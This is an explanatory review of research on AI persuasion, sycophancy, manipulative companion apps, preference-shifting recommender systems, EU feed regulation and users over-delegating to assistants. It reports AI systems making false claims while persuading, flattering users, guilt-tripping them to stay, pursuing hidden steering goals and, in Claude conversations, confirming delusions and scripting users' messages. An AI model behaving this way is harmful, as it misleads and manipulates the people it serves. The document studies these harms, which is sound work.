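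Facts and evidence made a bigger difference. Models told to use them moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The team also trained a scoring model to predict which replies would change minds, then had a chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help.

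The most persuasive models also made more false claims. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims in the conversations as accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to fill its arguments with information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

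The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. That is still bad for the user, who comes away with a changed opinion and a number of false beliefs.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested short conversations before the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts vote on psychedelics. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 adults talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It moved them by a couple of points, which one of the researchers described to Scientific American as "not a huge effect". The effect was still larger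 than those typically reported in studies of political advertising, and about a third of the shift across the experiments remained more than a month later. Here too the models relied on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were inaccurate. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to be truthful.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising more directly. In their first experiment, a conversation raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted under a minute, and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. The comparison is useful for a campaign that can get voters to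 either watch the video or talk to the chatbot, but less useful for judging which argues better. The results also complicate the finding about facts, because instructions to use information made some models slightly more persuasive but GPT-4.1 considerably less so.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, compared AI with professional and competitive persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written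 in their place, the debaters improved slightly, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

Speed seems to explain the gap. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the experiments, the groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, changed more minds.

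Participants were very poor at telling which claims were true. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Inaccurate claims were associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot, just as strongly as accurate claims were.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

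### From opinions to actions

Conversations with AI can change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as signing only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

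The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The most effective strategy for getting signatures was a mixture that included emotional appeals, making a concrete plan, and asking for small commitments before larger ones.

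Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A supporter of disarmament who signs a disarmament petition is acting on a view she already had, so her authenticity is less at risk than if the chatbot had given her the view. The method can still be objectionable. Another of the eight strategies was to make people dread how they would feel if they didn't sign, which can influence even someone who already supports the cause.

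Chatbots can also persuade people to give money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the same charity. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The stakes in all these studies were low, and people might be much more careful with their savings than with a small bonus.

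### Influence that is harder to notice

In an argument about the minimum wage, people can usually tell which position a chatbot is promoting, but other kinds of influence are harder to notice.

Software that suggests words as people write can change their opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. They argued for that answer more often in their posts, and their views in a survey afterwards also shifted towards it. In later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not reduce its effect. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence may later remember it as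 her own thought. Such influence is close to manipulation as the hidden-influence account describes it, except that nobody needs to have intended it.

Another is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, note that developers can accidentally encourage it by training models on the answers people prefer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot sided with them became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to fix the problem.

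Sycophancy is a problem for accounts that judge autonomy by where a belief came from. Before opening the app, the user already believed that her sister had started the quarrel, and the chatbot made her less likely to question that belief. John Christman's account fits this case better because it also requires that reflection be undistorted, and a partner who always agrees could plausibly distort it.

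In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied how popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, responded when users said goodbye. Many responses made users feel guilty for leaving or hinted that they were about to miss something. In experiments, such responses kept people chatting after saying goodbye, more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment. Like the open guilt trip discussed earlier, some of these tactics work even on people who recognize them.

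### Would it happen outside an experiment?

These effects would probably be smaller in ordinary life. Researchers paid nearly all the participants, and the conversations with expert and AI persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing rail policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A widely seen advertisement may therefore have more effect overall than a more persuasive chatbot that few people use.

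Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which people might not know in real life. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Knowing may have put some people on their guard and led others to report a change of mind because they thought the researchers wanted one.

The results from months later partly answer this objection, since people who were only being polite to the researchers would be unlikely to keep it up for ten months. Some of the change was probably real, but the remaining effect of 1.9 points is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that AI-generated content can match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, but that documented manipulation in the real world is not yet widespread.

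The strongest reply to the sceptics is that people now talk to chatbots without being paid to. Hundreds of millions do so every week, sometimes about politics, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Someone who asks her usual assistant how to vote has already given it her attention. If a company or government biased that assistant's answers, she might have fifty biased conversations a year. We can't learn from experiments with a single conversation whether the small effects would add up to a large one or whether people would stop responding after the first few.

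### When does a change of mind respect autonomy?

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then answered those reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by the same three researchers and others, found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

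*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a similar use of ChatGPT to argue people out of economic misconceptions. The model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people give some weight to the source of an argument, but it also means that an accusation of bias could lead people to dismiss good evidence against a mistaken belief.

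Changing someone's mind can fail to respect their autonomy even when the new belief is true. A chatbot could frighten someone into a true belief about vaccines without improving their grasp of the reasons for it. The conspiracy experiment is a better case because the chatbot responded to the reasons people had given. A participant who later learned exactly how the conversation had worked would probably have little to object to.

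The political experiments are harder to judge. Most of the chatbots offered arguments and evidence, as rational persuasion does, but someone given 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot evaluate many of them. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, which suggests that participants did little effective checking.

A defender of the chatbots could reply that more reasons should persuade people more, and that participants may have come across the one argument that mattered to them. Some evidence supports this. Psychologists generally find that opinions formed without much thought fade faster, yet the AI's effects kept at least as large a share of their original size as those of the slower human persuaders. I would not put much weight on this, because so little of either effect was left. In any case, designers can change the length of the messages. A chatbot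 that made three checkable points and waited for an answer would persuade fewer people, but those it did persuade would have a better claim to have made up their own minds.

### Marking manipulation during a chat

Another approach is to point out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to users during the conversation. Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that does this. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each reply that uses a manipulative tactic shows whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. If the user clicks on the reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting them and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary keeps count of the tactics across the whole conversation.

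The team tested the interface on 488 Americans who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. People moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting without the interface, and 3.3 points with it. People with the interface also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable.

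The interface changed people's opinions of the chatbot more than their plans to follow its advice. Many did not argue back. People with the interface simply carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more tended to shift more, although people who were harder to persuade may have been more inclined to argue.

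The interface worked much better than the warnings about writing assistants. This may be because it pointed to particular phrases, or because a chatbot's advice is easier to reject than words a person has already adopted. The opening notice may also have produced most of the effect, since the experiment did not test the parts separately.

Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results do not show how people would react if the interface wrongly flagged honest advice. That could happen often in practice. In the experiment, the interface took its labels from a plan in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would not share such a plan, so an interface would have to identify the tactics from the text alone. When the researchers had a language model try this, its labels barely agreed with those of two human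 readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

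## Do recommendation feeds follow people's preferences or change them?

A recommendation feed influences people through which posts it shows them, and in what order, over months or years. This influence is harder to examine than that of a chatbot, whose writing an investigator can read in a transcript, because other people write the posts and each one may be true and harmless. Platforms usually say that they show people what they like, while critics say that feeds also change what people like. Both can happen, so the dispute is mainly about how much feeds change preferences and whether that matters.

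### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens an app, the recommender system first selects perhaps a thousand candidate posts from millions. Some come from accounts she follows, while others come from similar accounts or are popular posts. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely she is to click, watch to the end, like, comment or share, based on her past behaviour and that of similar users. A formula combines these predictions into a single score, and the app shows the posts roughly in order of score.

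The company chooses how much each type of response counts. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post insulting her football team has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry comment, so it scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 and appears first. If a comment were worth only 2 points, the photo would score 0.12 and the insulting post 0.10, so the photo would appear first.

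A user's responses to the posts in her feed become training data. The system gets no data on how she would have responded to posts it didn't show her. If it wrongly guesses early on that she dislikes gardening, it may never correct that guess unless it sometimes shows her gardening posts anyway.

A feed that follows people's behaviour has only a rough guide to their preferences. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that sensationalist, moralising and toxic posts get more engagement, and that political tweets recommended by Twitter left users angry or sad. A feed can therefore serve people's preferences badly without changing them.

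### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the type A videos she is shown and 40% of the type B videos. Showing her ten A videos yields 6 clicks on average. Suppose also that after she has seen three B videos, her click rate on B rises to 90%. Showing her ten B videos then yields an average of 7.5 clicks, with 1.2 from the first three videos and 6.3 from the other seven.

A system that maximises the next click shows A, while one that maximises clicks over ten rounds shows B, because the later gains outweigh the early losses. The two plans are tied after five rounds, with three clicks each.

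The system can find this strategy without any concept of the user's tastes, by detecting across many users' records that more clicks tend to follow when it shows B early. Engineers can train for such long-run results with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which sequences bring the most reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders of this kind. They add that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on ordinary engagement measures, as long as she stayed engaged.

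Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users gradually adapted their preferences to what they expected the feed to offer. Users with preferences in some directions made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-run engagement shifted users' preferences towards one such region and achieved an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that looked only one step ahead. When the team valued users' choices by the preferences they had started with, the long-run recommender scored −0.08, meaning almost no value to users, compared with 1.99 for the one-step recommender.

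The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, though less. Limiting how far ahead a system optimises therefore weakens its incentive to change people, but it can still change them by accident.

The researchers propose that, before releasing a new recommender, companies use past records to predict how it would shift users' preferences. The companies would then penalise the system during training for causing shifts that depart from "safe" ones, such as how preferences would develop if the feed were random. In the simulation, this penalty raised the long-run system's score on users' original preferences from −0.08 to 6.21, but cut its engagement score by about 30%. A company that earns money from engagement would have to accept less of it.

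Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the same incentive in causal terms. A recommendation can change a user's interests, which affect her later clicks, and those clicks are the system's reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can increase its reward in this way. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition doesn't require intention, so it avoids one of the difficulties with defining manipulation. But nobody can observe what a system would have learned if its recommendations had not affected real users' preferences, so the definition is easier to apply in a simulation.

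In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side would make users keener on their own side. The system used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer a user's leanings. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, to make them more likely to click on left-wing articles later. It exploited every type of user except the centrist.

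These simulations show that standard training methods can find a strategy of changing users if one exists. They don't show that such a strategy exists for real people, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be changeable in ways that increased the system's reward. Field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarization. The worked example also depends heavily on the click rate for B rising from 40% to 90%. If it rose only to some level below about 69%, switching to B would not increase total clicks over ten rounds.

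### How much do real feeds change people?

In an early laboratory study, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a system's predicted rating for something, such as a television show, before they rated it themselves. When the researchers made the prediction artificially high or low, people's own ratings moved towards it. The prediction may have changed how much people enjoyed the show, or only the number they gave. Either way, a system trained on those ratings would learn partly from its own earlier predictions.

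Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, described earlier, covered nearly 700,000 users but changed only about one word in a thousand of what they wrote.

The best evidence that the worry is overstated comes from experiments during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Over three months, their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

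But turning an algorithm off may not reverse what it has already done. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

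The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose accounts would stay in their feeds even if they later went back to chronological order. By the end, people assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a change in preferences, because users chose whom to follow.

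The result is limited because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. They had chosen it, so they may respond to algorithms differently from other people. The experiment also covered only one platform in one summer. It found no effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties.

Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder feeds before the user sees them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) did this on X for 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign, using a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week with fewer such posts, people felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and after a week with more of them, about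 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of the site.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months, they compared the normal feeds with five alternatives, such as ones that promoted constructive posts or added news from varied sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being or news knowledge, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones.

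These experiments show that what a feed promotes can affect political feelings, at least slightly, but they give less support to the idea that platforms profit from making people hostile. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. In Stray and colleagues' test, the alternative feeds reduced daily use of Facebook and Reddit by less than 30 seconds each and increased use of X by about 20 seconds. However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalising rankings and rewarding engagement together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

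None of this settles whether any commercial feed has learned to change its users' preferences because doing so improves the metric it optimizes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later experiments compare feeds but do not isolate whether this kind of learning caused any change in users. They also mostly concern politics, where opinions may be harder to change than tastes in music or video.

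### When is a preference shaped by a feed still a person's own?

In the worked example, B could be jazz. A listener who has mostly heard pop hears three jazz pieces and loves them. If she learned that software had played them to increase her listening time, she would probably not mind much, since people also discover music through friends and radio stations. But B could also be videos about burglaries. After watching three, a viewer is anxious and watches nearly every one that appears. If she learned that the feed kept showing them because frightened people click more, she might no longer regard the interest as her own.

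The two cases produce the same 7.5 clicks, but John Christman's test of reflection distinguishes them. The jazz lover probably would not feel alienated from her new taste if she learned how she acquired it, but the anxious viewer might.

Jon Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach, is a less exact comparison for people who use feeds. The fox knows about the grapes, but a user may never learn what her feed left out. Although she is free to search for it, she is unlikely to look for something she has never heard of. Her preferences can therefore adapt to a narrow selection without the frustration that the fox felt first.

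Elster distinguished adaptation from learning partly by whether the change is reversible. The fox would want the grapes again if the branch dropped within reach, while someone who has learned to love jazz will still love it when pop comes back on. This test works poorly for feeds, because a lasting preference is weak evidence that the person has considered it. The X users who kept following activists after the algorithm was gone might have learned something, or they might just have kept seeing the same accounts.

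Christman's test also has a problem, because a feed may supply much of what people draw on when they reflect. After a year of burglary videos, the viewer may conclude that her fear is reasonable. The test would be fairer if she took it after a few weeks without the videos, and with the local crime figures in front of her.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty doesn't distinguish between the two cases either. It would discourage a shift towards jazz as well as one towards burglary videos if neither would have happened with a random feed. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, and they don't want recommenders that try to keep tastes fixed. Asking users would help. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses personalising feeds with survey answers and giving users more control, but notes that people often don't want to state their preferences.

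### The legal right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This version could be a chronological feed or a list of what is popular. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the rule also covers the selection of advertisements. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to choose and change their option at any time through an easy-to-reach control.

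The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 over how it implemented these rules on Facebook and Instagram. Bits of Freedom (2025) said that Meta hid the alternative feed behind a logo, and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved between sections.

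On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta in preliminary proceedings. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports the court's reasoning that someone who opens another section of an app has not deliberately chosen to return to profiling. The court found that making people choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option of a feed without profiling easy to reach. Meta argued that any order should lapse after that month's Dutch election, but also that it would need six to twelve months to comply. It made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait longer.

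On appeal, Meta stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law, but reserved the right to do so in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small downward arrow leading to the alternative feed was too obscure. It did not rule on the missing features because Bits of Freedom had made no formal claim about them, so the law may still leave platforms room to make the unprofiled feed less useful. Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May 2026. Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed the orders, and in August its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) told users that the choice was now theirs. The orders do not cover users in other countries.

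*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors, EY, had concluded in an official audit that Facebook's option was "directly and easily accessible". The Dutch court found that Meta had breached this same requirement, though the audit may have covered an earlier version of the interface. TikTok's auditors, KPMG, said they lacked the evidence to confirm that its controls had changed recommendations properly throughout the audit period. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises such audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

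### Do people use the controls?

In a 2024 YouGov poll publicised by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, 61% of EU citizens wanted social media feeds based on behavioural profiling switched off, but far fewer may switch them off themselves. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample of American X users, 24% were using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest were using the default algorithmic feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. X offered the two feeds as neighbouring tabs, so the share using a chronological feed could be lower where the option is harder to find.

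That is a poor basis for estimating use in Europe. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how often people use recommender controls, including the option without profiling.

If few people use an unprofiled feed, that would not prove they prefer profiling, since many may not know about the alternative or may find it inconvenient. An unprofiled feed also may not give people what they would want on reflection. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed showed participants more untrustworthy content, and on X, turning off the algorithm did not undo its earlier influence. The right to switch mainly protects agency, by giving people a real option, and does less to protect authenticity.

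A wider choice of feeds might do more. *Recommended Selves* discusses Francis Fukuyama's proposal for "middleware", independent services that users could plug into their accounts to filter and rank posts. A group of universities could offer a filter that favours reliable sources. This would spare users from adjusting dozens of settings, but they would have to trust whoever made the filter. Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar go further and propose AI assistants that learn what a person is looking for and find it for her, so she doesn't have to open the social network at all.

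## What happens to personal choice when people let an AI assistant decide?

Someone who hires an accountant gives up dozens of decisions about her tax return, but hardly anyone thinks this makes her less autonomous. She decided she had better uses for her weekend, and the accountant carries out that decision. She loses no autonomy because she delegates the task freely, as Sarah does in Prunkl's example when she asks John to buy her groceries.

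But this assumes several things about the accountant that may not be true of an AI assistant that plans a holiday or answers routine email.

### When is delegation an exercise of autonomy?

Suppose the client signs a form without realising that it also lets the accountant move her savings. She never chose to hand over that decision. Delegation therefore has to be informed. She needs to know roughly what she is handing over and to whom, but she doesn't need to know every step he will take.

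Suppose a client knowingly lets an adviser invest her savings, and he puts them in a fund that pays him a commission. His decisions serve his aims instead of hers, so delegation also requires loyalty. A loyal agent pursues the client's goals as she understands them, including some he thinks foolish.

A client who hands a task to an accountant must also be able to take it back. If the accountant keeps the only copy of the client's records and won't release them, the client stays bound by a choice she made freely five years ago, even after she has changed her mind.

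Finally, she has to remain able to judge the result. If she can no longer tell a careful return from a careless one, she can still dismiss the accountant but won't know when she should. She doesn't need to know how to prepare the return herself. Patients cannot assess a surgeon's technique, so they rely on licensing, second opinions and the courts. Users of AI assistants have much less of this protection, so they have to do more of the judging themselves.

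Not every lost skill matters, though. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The researchers think losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

These conditions are easiest to apply to tasks with a clear goal. An accountant can find ways for a client to pay less tax, but if she asks him whether to leave her husband, he has no goal of hers to serve until she works out what she wants. Many people now ask chatbots such questions.

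### How often do people hand over too much?

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, looked for cases of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of their examples, a woman wants to protect a forest but has no time to write to the planning authority, so she has an AI system write the letter. If the letter misstates her position, her action no longer fits her values, even though she could have written a better letter herself.

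Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a severe rating meant, for example, that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, it meant that the user systematically left moral questions to the chatbot. For actions, it meant that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic published the approximate rates.

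| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Many of the mild cases are hardly worrying, since asking "should I send this now?" could count as one. Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. It was also more common among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to the chatbot, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority.

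In some conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them, and users returned to ask what to say next.

Few of these users fit the accounts of manipulation discussed earlier, because they asked for the verdicts and scripts and seldom pushed back. The problem is more that they may not meet the conditions for delegation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her partner is a narcissist, for example, may not realise that its answer is based only on her side of the story, and so may not know what kind of judgement she is getting.

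The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users continued to hold the belief. In about 1 conversation in 5,600, users had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Many had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote, or "I should have listened to my own intuition." The team found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements.

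Regret is imperfect evidence of whether a message reflected its sender. People may disown a message because it got a bad reply, and someone whose scripted message got her a date may never ask whether it sounded like her.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs. As with sycophancy, training a chatbot only on such ratings could make the problem worse. Anthropic's own training method appeared less harmful than that in a test on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting replies with a standard model of human preferences barely changed the rate of disempowering replies.

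The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise was gradual, though, and the researchers could not identify its cause. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in chatbots, or complaints about ordinary mistakes may have made up less of the feedback as the models made fewer of them.

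The method examines one conversation at a time, so it cannot detect someone who slowly stops making her own decisions over a year, or who regrets a message but never tells Claude. The ratings are also rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as a success. The study covers only one company's chatbot and has no comparison with what the same people would have done after talking to a friend or to nobody.

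About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to OpenAI figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. Some studies of AI companions link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that chatbots relieve it. Lonely people may also use chatbots more, so the link does not show that heavy use causes loneliness.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

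Most of the direct evidence about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called polyps. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancerous) or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

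Zhou points out that the patients before and after differed in some respects and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Something other than the software could have caused the drop.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after the AI period did not differ significantly. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The software therefore helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but there was no clear sign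 that they learned anything lasting from it.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may persist while doctors use the software and fade after they stop. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

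For programmers, a bigger worry is that they may never acquire a skill at all. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly do better work with AI but are no better, or worse, at working without it afterwards. The results vary a lot with how the learner and the AI interact. A programmer could have an assistant write her code for an unfamiliar library (a ready-made collection of code), finish the job, and still be unable to find a bug in the code. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) likewise concludes that higher productivity does not necessarily bring more skill and can undermine it.

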